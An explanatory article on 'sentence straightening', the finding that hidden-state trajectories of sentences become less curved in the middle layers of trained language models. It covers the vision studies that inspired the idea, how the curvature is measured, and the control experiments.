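# Straightening of sentence trajectories across the layers of language models

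## The idea from vision: straighter paths are easier to predict

A language model, the kind of program behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, turns each word of a sentence into a long list of numbers, called a vector, and revises that vector many times before it makes a prediction. The vectors of one sentence, joined in reading order, form a path. Hosseini and Fedorenko (2023), in *Large language models implicitly learn to straighten neural sentence trajectories*, reported that in trained models, including GPT-2 and several others, this path bends less sharply halfway through the computation than at the start. This effect is called sentence straightening. They looked for it because of a theory that the brain re-encodes what the eye sees so that a very simple rule can predict what comes next.

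They propose that language models predict text in much the same way. To judge this proposal, readers need to know a little about how a language model works and more about the experiments on vision.

### What a language model computes

Text enters a language model as tokens. A token is a word or a piece of a word from a fixed vocabulary, and the model's task in training never varies: given the tokens so far, assign a probability to every vocabulary entry as the possible next token. Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues (2024), in *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models*, write the probability of a whole text as a chain of these predictions:

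P(t₁, …, tₙ) = P(t₁) × P(t₂ | t₁) × … × P(tₙ | t₁, …, tₙ₋₁)

Training adjusts the model's weights, the millions or billions of numbers that determine its behaviour, to make the model assign real text as high a probability as possible. An untrained model has the same structure but random weights. It is a useful control because any effect that also appears in it cannot be a result of learning.

Nearly all large language models are transformers. A transformer looks up each token's vector in a table with one vector per vocabulary entry, then passes the vectors through a stack of layers. A token's vector at a given layer is its hidden state there. GPT-2 XL, the OpenAI model on which Hosseini and Fedorenko did most of their work, has 48 layers and hidden states of 1,600 numbers, so a ten-token sentence gives ten points in a 1,600-dimensional space at every layer. The points at each layer, in order,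 are the sentence's trajectory at that layer, and the difference between two consecutive points is a step.

A layer adds to the hidden state and leaves the old content in the sum:

new hidden state = old hidden state + attention output + feed-forward output

Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, call this running total the residual stream. Every layer takes its input from the stream and adds its result to it.

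The feed-forward part processes each token's vector separately, while attention carries information from one token to another. For a given token, attention computes weights, summing to one, over only that token and the earlier ones. It then transforms the vectors at those positions and adds their weighted sum to the token's hidden state. Without attention, a model could guess the next token only from the current one, for example by learning that "Obama" often follows "Barack".

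After the last layer, one more matrix converts the hidden state of the latest token into a score for each vocabulary entry, and a standard function turns the scores into probabilities.

### Why a bent path is hard to extrapolate

A greyscale video frame of 512 by 512 pixels is a point with 262,144 coordinates, one brightness value per pixel, and a clip is a sequence of such points. The path through these points zigzags even when the filmed motion is smooth, as when a person walks across the scene. Hénaff, Bai and colleagues (2021) explain why in *Primary visual cortex straightens natural video trajectories*. Inertia keeps objects on locally straight courses in three-dimensional space, but a pixel's brightness can jump whenever a sharp edge crosses it, an object disappears behind another or the light changes.

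In 2019 Olivier Hénaff, Robbe Goris and Eero Simoncelli proposed that the visual system undoes this bending. Their perceptual straightening hypothesis (they also call it temporal straightening) is that the brain transforms natural visual input into internal states that follow a straighter path over time than the pixels do. The gain would be cheap prediction. On a straight path with even steps, one can guess the next state by repeating the last step:

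x̂ₜ₊₁ = xₜ + (xₜ − xₜ₋₁)

Linear extrapolation predicts that the next step will repeat the last one, so its accuracy depends on the angle between them. A sequence's curvature is the average of these angles, from 0° for a straight line to 180° for a path that doubles back on itself at every point. If all steps have the same length, an angle of θ gives an error of 2 sin(θ/2) step lengths, which rises from zero at 0° to two steps at 180°. At 60° the error is exactly one step, the same as from predicting no change, so linear extrapolation is more accurate than that prediction only at smaller angles. A predictor with adjustable weights can do better on bent paths, and the 2019 team also tried several of those.

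### Measuring a path in someone's head

An angle in pixel space can be computed directly from the pixel values, but the coordinates of an image in perception can't be observed. Hénaff, Goris and Simoncelli therefore inferred perceptual angles from people's mistakes. On each trial an observer saw three images in a row, for 200 milliseconds each, with half-second gaps. The first and third were two different frames of the same 11-frame clip, and the middle one repeated one of them. The observer pressed a button to say whether the first or the last was the odd one out. The more often an observer confuses two frames, the closer together they must lie in that person's internal representation. A thousand trials per clip gave an estimate of the distance between every pair of frames.

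The distances between frames determine the shape of the path. If frames 1, 2 and 3 lie on a straight line, the distance from 1 to 3 equals the distance from 1 to 2 plus the distance from 2 to 3. If the path bends at frame 2, the distance from 1 to 3 is less than that sum, and the difference grows as the bend gets sharper.

With about 18 trials per pair, though, the estimates are noisy, and reading the angles off the best-fitting path biases them towards 90°, the typical angle between two random directions in a high-dimensional space. The team therefore estimated the curvature directly, averaging over the many paths that could have produced an observer's answers. They also ran the same analysis on simulated observers who could tell frames apart as well as the real ones but whose internal path had exactly the curvature of the pixels. Any straightening in the simulated data would have meant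 the method was faulty.

In a clip of a person walking in front of a cyclist, the path's curvature was 99° in pixels and 8° in one observer's perception. If all steps were the same length, linear extrapolation would miss by about one and a half steps in pixels and about a seventh of a step in perception. This 91° drop in curvature is much larger than the median drop of 23° across all 35 pairings of clip and observer, which came from 12 clips and 18 people.

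The first of the three experiments used the natural clips. The other two used sequences that follow a straight line in pixel space. In the second experiment, the same observers judged artificial sequences that fade from the first frame of a clip to its last. Nothing in the real world looks like such a fade, because its middle frames are double exposures. In the third, a single image gains contrast step by step, which resembles real events such as a change in fog.

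| Sequence | Path in pixel space | Median change, human observers | Median change, simulated observers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Natural clip | Bent | −23° | +4° |
| Fade from first to last frame | Straight | +53° | +29° |
| Gradual change of contrast | Straight | +31° | +21° |

The simulated observers show an increase of 29° for a truly straight path because an angle cannot go below zero, so noise can only raise the estimate. The difference between the two columns is therefore the fairer measure. It is roughly 27° of straightening for natural clips, 24° of added bending for fades and 10° for contrast changes.

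The fades are stronger evidence for the hypothesis than the natural clips, because they show that human vision doesn't straighten every sequence. It straightens the kinds of sequences that tend to occur in the world, but bends a fade, which is unnatural and starts out straight in pixel space. The more flexible predictors showed the same difference. For a predictor that combines the last four frames with fitted weights, the error (as a percentage of the average step size) was a median of 21 percentage points lower on the perceptual path than on the pixel path for natural clips, and 66 points higher for fades.

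The experiments show that human perception puts natural clips into a form from which linear prediction would work well, but nobody asked the observers to predict anything. The team acknowledged this limitation and called for a new kind of experiment to find out whether people do predict by extrapolating along the straightened path.

### Recordings from visual cortex

The 2021 study by Hénaff and colleagues looked for straightening in neurons. The team inserted electrode arrays into the primary visual cortex (V1), the first cortical stage of vision, of four anaesthetised macaques and recorded from seven populations of up to a few dozen neurons each. The stimuli were 20 natural sequences, from ten clips at two magnifications, and 20 matching fades. The team showed the frames one at a time in random order, 50 times over, with a blank screen in between, and then sorted the responses back into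 film order. Shuffling the frames removes any systematic contribution from motion-sensitive mechanisms or from adaptation to the preceding frame, so any remaining straightening must come from how V1 encodes a single still image.

On natural clips, the neural path had a median curvature 9.9° lower than that of a simulated population that preserved the pixel path. On fades, it was 24.4° higher. Both differences are in the same direction as in human perception, but the results varied widely. Of 127 recordings with natural clips, only 23 were straighter than the simulation by a statistically significant margin. Clips full of dense texture straightened more than clips of isolated objects. A conventional model of V1 cells predicted fairly well which natural clips would straighten most (a correlation of 0.63 across clips), mainly because complex cells pool their inputs in a way that makes them insensitive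 to small shifts in position. However, the model greatly underestimated the amount of straightening, predicting a median of only 0.6°.

Ten degrees in V1 is also well short of the roughly 30° in human perception. The electrodes may have missed the neurons that responded most strongly, or later visual areas may straighten the path further. Nguyen, Bai and colleagues (2026) offer evidence for the second explanation in a conference abstract, *The second visual area straightens natural video trajectories*. In two awake macaques, they measured a median drop in curvature of 2.7° in V1 and 10.5° in V2, the next area along. They also checked whether the position of the image in the visual field could explain the gap between monkeys and people, and found human straightening of 40° to 59° at every position they tested, from the centre of gaze to the periphery. The study used only two animals, and its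 V1 figure is smaller than the one from 2021. But if straightening does build up from one stage to the next, a network with many layers is a natural place to look for it.

### Networks that classify images

The 2019 team had already run their clips through AlexNet, an image network with five convolutional layers, trained to name the object in a photograph. AlexNet straightened none of the natural videos. Several deeper classifiers, one with 152 layers, made the paths more curved than they were in the pixels. A simple two-stage model of the retina and V1, with no training on object labels, straightened the same clips, though less than people do.

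Depth and nonlinear processing are therefore not sufficient for straightening. The classifiers should have been able to approximate the two-stage model, but training on object labels did not lead them to do so, because a network that labels photographs one by one gains nothing from a representation in which the next frame is easy to predict. Hénaff, Goris and Simoncelli concluded only that training to recognize static objects does not produce straightening. Hosseini and Fedorenko later took the result as a hint that straightening might emerge only in systems whose objective involves prediction.

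The failure of image classifiers to straighten paths led to the conjecture that straightening requires training on prediction, but later work on vision has given mixed evidence. Niu, Savin and Simoncelli (2024), in *Learning predictable and robust neural representations by straightening image sequences*, used straightness as the training objective and obtained predictive representations, which supports the claim that straight paths help prediction. *LeWorldModel* (2026) describes a network that learns from pixels to predict its own next internal state. Its paths grew straighter during training on a simulated pushing task, although the objective did not reward straightness. But the proposed explanation is that the straightening was a side effect of constraining the states at each moment separately while leaving their arrangement over time free. Training on prediction is also not necessary,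 since *Brain-like representational straightening of natural movies in robust feedforward neural networks* (2023) reports straightening in image classifiers whose training made them robust to small, deliberately misleading changes in the input.

### From frames to tokens

Language models seemed the obvious next test because they are trained to predict, and text, like video, comes in order. Hosseini and Fedorenko used the curvature measure from the vision studies, but applied it to tokens instead of frames. They treated the model's layers as the counterpart of the successive stages of the visual system, and measured changes in curvature relative to the first layer, as the vision studies did relative to the pixels.

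For a trained model, they expected curvature to fall from the early layers to the deeper ones, though it might rise again near the output, where the model has to turn its internal states back into words. This loosens the test somewhat, because a dip anywhere in between would satisfy it. For an untrained model they expected no systematic change. The comparison matters because a drop that also appeared with random weights would come from the architecture. If models use straight paths to predict, then models that predict better should straighten more. Text that a model writes by always choosing its most probable token should also follow a straighter path than human text with the same opening. Sentences full of unexpected words should stay more bent, at least in the deeper layers.

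The proposal also changes the task, since language models are trained to predict the next token, while linear extrapolation predicts the next hidden state. Hosseini and Fedorenko connect the two by supposing that the model first predicts its next internal state and then maps that state to a word. A transformer's design does not require this. The transformer computes the next token's probabilities from the current token's final-layer hidden state, and the next token's hidden state does not exist until that token has entered the model. Attention does give the model access to earlier hidden states, so it could in principle compute the most recent change in hidden state and add it to the current one, but the shape of the path alone is not enough to establish whether it does.

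A sentence also has no continuous motion between its tokens. Neighbouring video frames show nearly the same scene a fraction of a second apart, and one could film the moments in between, but there is no halfway point between "lazy" and "dog". The visual system can recover a moving object's straight course from the zigzag path of the pixels, and text has no evident counterpart to that course. Meaning and topic may drift slowly enough over a sentence to serve the same purpose, but this is a guess, unlike the inertia of physical objects.

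The baseline also differs. A film's pixel values don't depend on the observer, but the first layer of a language model is learned during training, so a change in curvature relative to that layer compares one learned representation with another.

Language models also differ from the vision experiments in how responses depend on earlier inputs. In the vision experiments every frame appeared as a still image, and in the monkey recordings the frames came in random order, so a response could not systematically depend on the frames before it. In a language model, each hidden state from the first attention layer on contains information from earlier tokens, and neighbouring tokens draw on almost the same information. This overlap alone could make the path through their hidden states smoother, a possibility that the design of the vision experiments excluded.

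## How the curvature of a sentence is measured

Hosseini and Fedorenko reduced the path of each sentence at each layer to one number, its average angle. The baseline for interpreting this number is 120°, the average angle of a path through completely unrelated points, rather than the 90° one might expect.

### From hidden states to an angle

Take one sentence of n tokens and one layer of the model, and call the hidden states at that layer x₁, x₂, …, xₙ. The calculation has four stages:

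1. Subtract each hidden state from the next to get n − 1 steps: vₖ = xₖ₊₁ − xₖ.
2. Compute the angle between each pair of consecutive steps: cₖ = arccos( vₖ · vₖ₊₁ / (‖vₖ‖ ‖vₖ₊₁‖) ).
3. Average the n − 2 angles to get the sentence's curvature at that layer.
4. Subtract the sentence's curvature at the first layer to get the change.

The dot in stage 2 means multiplying two vectors coordinate by coordinate and adding up the products. Dividing the result by the lengths of both steps gives the cosine of the angle between them, and the arccosine converts that cosine to an angle in degrees.

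Suppose three tokens sit at (0,0), (2,0) and (3,1). The steps between them are (2,0) and (1,1), with dot product 2 and lengths 2 and √2. The cosine of the angle between the steps is 2 / (2√2) ≈ 0.707, so the angle is 45°. A fourth token at (2,2) adds the step (−1,1), which is at a right angle to the previous one. The curvature of the four-token path is the average of the two angles, (45° + 90°) / 2 = 67.5°. If the same sentence had a curvature of 100° at the first layer, the change is −32.5°. The calculation is the same in GPT-2 XL, but with 1,600 coordinates instead of two.

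Hosseini and Fedorenko report the change with this sign, so straightening appears as a negative number. *Context Structure Reshapes the Representational Geometry of Language Models* (Hosseini, Li and colleagues, 2026) reverses the subtraction, so a larger positive number means a straighter path. Both papers use the first layer whose hidden states contain information from earlier tokens as the baseline, so the change doesn't include any straightening within that layer.

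Shifting, rotating or uniformly enlarging the whole path does not change the angle between consecutive steps. The angle also does not depend on the lengths of the steps, which affect how well the next step can be predicted. If one step is (1,0) and the next is (3,0), the angle is 0°, but predicting that the first step will repeat gives an error of two units. For steps of lengths a and b at an angle θ, the error of linear extrapolation is √(a² + b² − 2ab cos θ), so a small angle gives a small error only when the lengths are also similar. King, Fedorenko and Hosseini (2026), in *Representational Curvature Modulates Behavioral Uncertainty in Large Language Models*, therefore track the average step length and the average length of the hidden states as separate quantities.

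### The path of one token through the layers

The hidden states of a sentence form a grid, with one row per layer and one column per token. A sentence trajectory runs along a row. Some studies instead follow a column, which is the path of a single token's vector through the layers. *The Curved Spacetime of Transformer Architectures* (Di Sipio, Diaz-Rodriguez and Serrano, 2025) applies the same arccosine formula to these columns.

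A sentence's path from token to token within a layer can bend independently of each token's path through the layers. If a layer added the same vector to every token's hidden state, every token's path could turn sharply while the sentence's path kept exactly the same shape, because the added vector cancels when one token's state is subtracted from its neighbour's. Evidence that a token's vector zigzags through the layers is therefore not evidence against straight sentence trajectories, or vice versa.

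He, Homan and Hinzen (2026), in *Linguistic boundaries emerge from pressure-constrained processing dynamics*, measured both paths in one model, Qwen3-4B. Both became straighter at the last word of a sentence, so "straighter trajectories" could refer to either. The term "curvature" can also be misleading. In *Geometry of Divergence* (2026), "temporal curvature" is the cosine of the angle, computed on a path with one hidden state per turn of a conversation. A value of 1 means a perfectly straight path, so higher "curvature" means less bending.

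### Why random points give 120°

Two random directions in a space with many dimensions are almost perpendicular. In *Trajectory Dynamics in Language Model Hidden States Predict Human Processing Costs*, Barenholtz (2026) gives 0.029 as the expected absolute cosine between random vectors with 768 coordinates, so the angle between them is typically within two degrees of 90°.

Consecutive steps on a path are a different matter, because they share a point. Let x₁, x₂ and x₃ be three unrelated points with mean zero and the same average squared length S. (Shifting the path to make the mean zero doesn't affect the angles.) The dot product of the two steps is

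(x₂ − x₁) · (x₃ − x₂) = x₂·x₃ − x₂·x₂ − x₁·x₃ + x₁·x₂

The dot products of two different points average zero, which leaves −x₂·x₂, with an average of −S. The squared length of each step averages 2S. The cosine is therefore about −S/(2S) = −1/2, and the angle is 120°. The minus sign comes from the middle point, which ends the first step and begins the second. If x₂ lies far out in some direction, the first step goes out that way and the second comes back.

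Dividing one average by another only approximates the average angle, though the approximation is good in high dimensions, where lengths and dot products vary little. The exact average follows from the triangle formed by the three points, whose angles add up to 180°. When the points are unrelated draws from the same distribution, all three angles have the same average, which must be 60°. The path turns at the middle point by 180° minus the triangle's angle there, or 120° on average. This holds in any number of dimensions and for a distribution of any shape.

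Joining the hidden states of a real sentence in random order also gives a curvature of 120° on average, because the average over all possible orders is 120° for any set of distinct points. A departure from 120° therefore depends on the order of the points and can't come from the shape of their cloud alone.

Hosseini and Fedorenko used a simulation to check the angle expected by chance. They generated 8,408 random paths, one for each sentence in their corpus. Each path had 6 to 19 points, and each point had 1,600 coordinates drawn from a normal distribution. The paths had an average curvature of 119.99°, close to that of real sentences in the input layer of GPT-2 XL.

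Di Sipio and colleagues use 90° as their reference because their random paths consist of random steps instead of random points. They keep the real step lengths but replace each direction with a random one, so the next direction is unpredictable. The chance angle for a path through unrelated points is 120°. A path with a curvature of 100° is therefore 20° straighter than a path through random points, but 10° more bent than one made of random steps.

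The shared point can also distort related measures. Barenholtz fits a line to the hidden states of the preceding words and compares its direction with the step to the current word, using 0.029 as the chance level. With three preceding words, the fitted line is parallel to x₃ − x₁, and the step to the current word is x₄ − x₃. Because x₃ appears in both with opposite signs, unrelated points would give a cosine of about −1/2, or 0.5 in absolute value. The chance level of 0.029 is right only for later steps, which share no point with the fitted line.

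### How straight is 110°?

In the middle layers of GPT-2 XL, the average angle is roughly 110°. This is below chance, but the path is still far from straight. The cosine of 110° is −0.34, so a typical step partly reverses the one before it.

The following table gives the prediction error, in step lengths, at several angles for a path with steps of equal length. The predictor in the final column multiplies the last step by the number that minimizes the error, which is cos θ and can be negative. The remaining error is sin θ.

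| Angle | Repeat the last step | Predict no change | Best multiple of the last step |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0° | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| 60° | 1.00 | 1 | 0.87 |
| 90° | 1.41 | 1 | 1.00 |
| 110° | 1.64 | 1 | 0.94 |
| 120° | 1.73 | 1 | 0.87 |

When the angle falls from 120° to 110°, repeating the last step predicts the next state slightly better, but still much worse than predicting no change. The adjustable predictor's error rises. At 120° its best prediction is the midpoint of the last two states, which is sensible when the points are unrelated. As the angle falls towards 90°, the last step becomes less informative, and going forwards helps only below 90°. A drop from 120° to 110° is therefore real structure, but on its own it doesn't make the next state easier to predict from the last step.

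A path could be much straighter in some of the 1,600 coordinates than the average over all of them suggests. If a steady drift in one direction accounted for about a tenth of the squared step length, and unrelated jumps for the rest, the overall angle would be 110°. A model could in principle pick out the drift and extrapolate it. The average angle can't distinguish this case from one in which every part of the path is slightly straighter than chance.

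### Choices that change the result

Curvature at a layer and its change from the first layer can lead to different conclusions. Hosseini and Fedorenko trained four copies of a 12-layer GPT-2 on 1 million to 1 billion tokens. Straightening, measured as the change from the first layer, levelled off at 100 million tokens, but absolute curvature kept falling with more data. These results could both be true if curvature at the first layer also fell, because the subtraction cancels any drop the two layers share.

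Curvature can be measured with one point per token or one point per word. A long word may consist of several tokens, so using tokens adds steps inside the word. Hosseini and Fedorenko used tokens throughout, except when they compared curvature with the predictability of words. Barenholtz gets one point per word by taking the hidden state of the word's last token. Averaging over all the word's tokens instead would give different points and therefore different angles. Hosseini and Fedorenko don't report how much the curvature of the same sentences changes between tokens and words.

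A six-token sentence has only four angles, so its average is noisy, and Hosseini and Fedorenko therefore used no sentence shorter than six words (the longest had 19). They gave every sentence equal weight, so a single angle in a six-token sentence counts about four times as much as one in a 19-token sentence. He and colleagues found that curvature across words rises just before the end of a sentence, drops to its lowest value at the final word and then recovers, so leaving off the last word would raise the sentence's average curvature. The overall pattern still seems to hold when sentences are cut short. When Hosseini and Fedorenko took 8,408 samples of web text and cut them to the same lengths, often in mid-sentence, curvature again started near 120° and fell towards the deeper layers.

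An average over a whole sentence can't be matched to the prediction of one particular token, so King and colleagues use contextual curvature, the average of the last three angles before a prediction. Three angles span five hidden states, and the model computes the next token's probabilities from the last of these. The researchers chose three angles because longer windows did no better at predicting the model's uncertainty about the next token. Choosing a window by its results could make the relationship between curvature and uncertainty look stronger than it is, but they also tried windows of one, two, five and ten angles. The relationship was strongest in the middle layers for every window, and it weakened for windows of five or more angles.

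**The first token.** In many trained transformers, the hidden state of the first token grows far longer than the others after a few layers and shrinks again near the output. The step from it to the second token then has almost the same direction wherever the second token lies. If the points were otherwise unrelated, the first angle would be about 90° instead of 120°. That would lower the average by 3.75° in a ten-token sentence, which has eight angles, and by 7.5° in a six-token one. Such a reduction is a large share of a 10° drop, and it would appear in the middle layers of trained models, where the hypothesis predicts straightening. Hosseini and Fedorenko don't mention leaving out the first token. However, the first token can't explain the whole drop, because King and colleagues also find the lowest curvature in the middle layers, and they analyse only predictions beyond the sixth position,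 which excludes the first token. Recomputing the 2023 curves without the first token would show how much of the drop depends on it.

A few coordinates of the hidden state may be much larger than the rest. If such a coordinate has the same value for every token, it cancels in the subtraction. If it varies widely from token to token, it can dominate the angle. With only one coordinate, every angle would be either 0° or 180°. Unrelated points would reverse direction two times out of three, so the average would again be 120°, but individual sentences would vary widely around it. Dominant coordinates therefore make the measure noisier and tie it to a small part of what the model represents, but they don't shift the chance angle. Neither Hosseini and Fedorenko nor King and colleagues report the curvature after rescaling all coordinates to the same variance, which would test the effect of dominant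 coordinates directly.

### Other measures of straightness

Hosseini and colleagues used three other measures in addition to the angle, all computed on stretches of seven tokens. The first is Menger curvature. Three points that don't lie on a line determine a circle, and their Menger curvature is one divided by the circle's radius, so a sharper bend gives a smaller circle and a higher value. If the points form a triangle with sides a, b and c and area K, their Menger curvature is 4K / (abc).

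This quantity normally depends on the lengths of the steps, but Hosseini and colleagues first rescale every step to length 1. The triangle then has two sides of length 1, a third side of length 2 cos(θ/2) and an area of ½ sin θ. Substituting these gives

4K / (abc) = 2 sin θ / (2 cos(θ/2)) = 2 sin(θ/2)

The result depends only on the angle, and it equals the error of linear extrapolation on a path with equal steps, as in the second column of the table above. Menger curvature on unit steps is therefore the angle on a different scale, so agreement between the two is not independent confirmation. Their averages over a sentence can differ slightly because the conversion isn't linear, though it is nearly linear between 90° and 120°.

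Hosseini and colleagues compared short with long contexts and reported an effect of 0.75 standard deviations for the angle and 1.39 for Menger curvature. These measures are nearly equivalent, so they should give similar effects on the same paths. They also describe the Menger scale as running from 0 for random paths to 2 for points on a line, but the formula gives 0 for a straight line, about 1.73 for random points and values approaching 2 for a full reversal. The calculation they ran may differ from the formula they printed.

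The other two measures describe how far the points spread in different directions. Both start from a principal component analysis, which finds the direction in which the points vary most, then the direction at right angles to it with the most remaining variance, and so on. Call the variances along these directions λ₁, λ₂, λ₃ and so on, from largest to smallest. The participation ratio, which Hosseini and colleagues use as a measure of effective dimensionality, is

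(λ₁ + λ₂ + …)² / (λ₁² + λ₂² + …)

If the points vary equally in m directions and not at all in others, the ratio is m. With variances of 8, 1 and 1, the ratio is 100/66, or about 1.5, so the points lie nearly along a line. Elongation is 1 − λ₂/λ₁, which is 0.875 here. It is 1 when all the variance lies in one direction and 0 when the first two directions have equal variance. It does not depend on the variance in any direction after the second.

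Neither measure takes the order of the tokens into account. Shuffling the hidden states of a sentence leaves both unchanged, while the average angle goes to 120°. A path that jumps back and forth between two points has the lowest possible participation ratio and the highest possible elongation, just like a straight line, although it reverses direction at every point. For a stretch of seven tokens, the measures compare as follows:

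| Measure | Straight line | Unrelated points | Reversal at every point | Depends on token order |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average angle | 0° | 120° | 180° | Yes |
| Menger curvature, unit steps | 0 | 1.73 | 2 (limit) | Yes |
| Participation ratio | 1 | Close to 6 | 1 | No |
| Elongation | 1 | Close to 0 | 1 | No |

The participation ratio and elongation add information that the angle lacks, but a drop in dimensionality alone isn't evidence that the path has become straighter.

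Barenholtz tests extrapolation directly with trajectory extrapolation error, the distance between a word's hidden state and the point predicted by a straight line fitted to the states of the preceding words. With three preceding words, whose states are x₁, x₂ and x₃, the prediction is (4x₃ + x₂ − 2x₁) / 3. Unlike the angle, this error takes step lengths into account, as a test of extrapolation should. But it grows with the overall size of the hidden states, so comparing it across layers or models requires rescaling it first, for example by the average step length, as the vision studies did.

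## How curvature changes from the first layer to the last

In GPT-2 XL, the path of a sentence starts about as bent as a path through random points, straightens by roughly ten degrees by the middle of the network, and then either stays that way or bends again. Hosseini and Fedorenko found this in the first of their four experiments, using 8,408 English sentences of 6 to 19 words and all 48 layers. They and others have since repeated the measurement with random weights, different text, missing components and different architectures, and each variation rules out some explanations of the straightening but not others.

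### The curve in GPT-2 XL

The average curvature over all sentences falls from close to 120° in the first layer to close to 110° around layer 20. Individual sentences range from roughly 110° to 130° in the first layer and from roughly 100° to 120° at layer 20. Although these ranges overlap, every sentence is straighter in the middle layers than in the first.

The drop in curvature is too large to be explained by chance variation. Nearly all of the random paths that Hosseini and Fedorenko simulated had an average angle between 118° and 122°. Even in the first layer, where real sentences have about the same average angle as the random paths, they vary much more, so their tokens are not simply unrelated points.

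Past the middle of the network, curvature rises on average. Some sentences keep roughly the same curvature until the last layer, while others return towards their first-layer value. Hosseini and Fedorenko attribute the rise to the model having to turn its internal states back into words, whose space they call "inherently nonlinear".

The design of GPT-2 makes this a sensible guess. The model uses the same table of token vectors for input and output, and it scores each possible next token by the dot product of its vector with the final hidden state. To give "dog" a high probability, the final hidden state has to point towards the vector for "dog". If the final hidden states were exactly the vectors of the next tokens, their path would be the input path shifted by one token, and about as curved.

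The late rise in curvature may come from the model turning the sentence into predictions, but no one seems to have tested this explanation. It was described in 2023 as "plausibly" the reason, and in 2026 Hosseini and colleagues, who saw the same rise in a much larger model, still only suspected it. It also doesn't account for the sentences that stay straight to the end, since the model has to turn those into predictions too.

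The oversized hidden state of the first token could also contribute to the late rise in curvature, because it shrinks again near the output. But this can't be the whole explanation, because King and colleagues left out the first positions and still found that curvature in GPT-2 XL was lowest around layer 23 and higher after it. To test directly whether preparing to produce the next word bends the path, one could remove from each late hidden state the part that lies along the vectors of the most probable next tokens, then measure the angles again. If it does, most of the rise should disappear.

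### The same network with random weights

Hosseini and Fedorenko ran the same sentences through an untrained GPT-2 XL and found no systematic change in curvature from layer to layer. For both the trained and untrained models, they also selected the 300 sentences whose curvature dropped most between the first layer and any later one. This selection favours the untrained model because it picks out drops that occurred by chance. Curvature still differed clearly between the two groups after layer 10, as did the two models' averages over all 8,408 sentences.

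The same result appears in a second model, the 2.8-billion-weight version of Pythia. Its developers published copies saved during training, and King and colleagues measured several of them. At the start of training, curvature was high in every layer and differed little between layers. The dip in the middle layers developed later.

The drop in curvature therefore requires training. The architecture alone, with its 48 layers, residual stream and attention, does not produce it.

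The control with random weights is weaker evidence against the idea that training teaches the model to mix tokens in a way that happens to smooth the path. With random weights, attention spreads fairly evenly over all the earlier tokens, so it adds something like their running average to each hidden state. For a series of unrelated vectors, by the tenth token this average changes only about a fifteenth as much per step as the vectors themselves do. It therefore nearly cancels when one hidden state is subtracted from the next, and the angles between steps barely change.

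Trained attention can concentrate on a few recent tokens. If it averages the last two, the steps along the trajectory are half as long as the steps between the tokens themselves, which is enough to affect the angles between steps. The untrained network also mixes tokens, but not in this way, so its constant curvature across layers doesn't rule out smoothing learned in training.

### Web text, longer passages and shuffled words

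For the 8,408 sentences, Hosseini and Fedorenko limited the nouns to the 100,000 most common in English and removed abbreviations and capitalised words. Curvature dropped similarly in their samples from OpenWebText, a public collection of web text, so the drop was not caused by this selection and does not require complete sentences. However, both collections consist of short stretches of text.

Curvature changes across layers in a similar way for longer text. LAMBADA is a set of narrative passages in which people can guess the last word from the whole passage but not from the final sentence alone. King and colleagues measured curvature in GPT-2 XL on these passages and found that it was lowest around layer 23. In Pythia-2.8B, curvature was also lowest in the middle of the network.

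Hosseini and colleagues measured the curvature of 600 LAMBADA passages in the base version of Gemma-2-27B, a Google model with 27 billion weights and 46 layers. The base version has had no further training to follow instructions or hold conversations. The path began to straighten in the early layers, was straightest in layers 15 to 25, and gradually became more bent again towards the output. Gemma-2-27B has about 17 times as many weights as GPT-2 XL, so the effect isn't limited to small models from 2019.

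For comparison, Hosseini and colleagues shuffled the tokens within each passage before running the model, so it computed new hidden states for the scrambled text. They then measured the path in the scrambled order and found less straightening. Reordering the finished hidden states instead would have been uninformative, because it would give an average curvature of 120° for any text.

Comparing real and shuffled text in the same trained model holds constant much of what differs between a trained and an untrained network, including the weights. The words, their frequencies and the length of the passage also stay the same. The comparison therefore rules out that a trained model straightens any sequence of tokens to the same degree. The first hidden state usually grows long whatever the token is, so it should lower the average curvature about equally in real and shuffled text and can't account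 for much of the difference between them.

Hosseini and colleagues conclude that straightening reflects "the construction of predictable token sequences", but shuffling destroys grammar and meaning as well as predictability, so the control doesn't isolate predictability. In normal text, neighbouring tokens often belong to the same phrase, and attention can draw on the same earlier words for both. Scrambled text has few such phrases. If shared information between neighbours straightens the trajectory, shuffling should weaken that effect too.

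The four comparisons exclude different things:

| Comparison | What it excludes as a full explanation | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Random paths | The geometry of high-dimensional space | Any effect of the network or the text |
| Untrained network | The architecture with random weights | Learned smoothing as well as learned prediction |
| Web text | The choice and tidying of the sentences | Other kinds of text, such as computer code |
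| Shuffled tokens | Trained weights acting equally on any input; word frequency | Whether grammar, shared context or predictability matters |

### Removing parts of the network

Hosseini and Fedorenko tested which parts of GPT-2 XL straighten the path by disabling one component at a time and remeasuring the curvature of 2,000 sentences. They did this for the attention keys, the attention projection and the feed-forward part in each of layers 5, 15, 25, 35 and 45. Attention sets its weights by comparing a query vector from the current token with a key vector from each token it can draw on. The projection is the matrix that converts attention's combined result into the vector added to the hidden state.

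Disabling attention in the early layers had the strongest effect, making the path straighten less than in the intact model. Since only attention moves information between tokens, this result links the straightening to the information each hidden state receives from neighbouring tokens. General damage to the model is a less likely explanation, because disabling the feed-forward part of an early layer also changes the input to every later layer but affected the curvature less.

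Comparing the effects of disabling the keys and removing the projection could show whether straightening depends on which tokens attention draws on. If disabling the keys means setting them to zero, attention still mixes tokens but gives every available token the same weight. Without the projection, no information passes between tokens in that layer. If both removals reduced straightening equally, it would depend on attention favouring some tokens over others, but if only removing the projection reduced it, uniform mixing would be enough. Hosseini and Fedorenko summarise the result for attention as a whole and don't say what replaced the disabled parts.

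The experiment also can't establish whether straight paths help the model predict. Hosseini and Fedorenko point out that testing this would require changing the curvature alone and then checking the predictions. Disabling attention removes information that the model needs for prediction regardless of curvature, so worse predictions afterwards would be little evidence that straight paths help.

### Other ways of passing information between tokens

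The supplement to the 2023 paper reports the same measurement on three more models trained to predict the next token, again comparing each with an untrained copy. Pythia-1.4B and OPT-1.3B are transformers close to GPT-2 XL in size. RWKV-169M is a much smaller recurrent network, which updates a running summary of the text at each token instead of using attention to look back at earlier tokens. In all three, curvature fell across the layers of the trained copy only. The drop in RWKV was at most about seven degrees.

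The path also straightens in Pythia, which adds no position vectors to its tokens and instead uses position when computing the attention weights. Position vectors are therefore not necessary for the effect, though they may add to it in GPT-2. GPT-2 adds a learned vector to each token to mark its position in the text, and if neighbouring positions have similar vectors, these could give the path a steady drift unrelated to the words.

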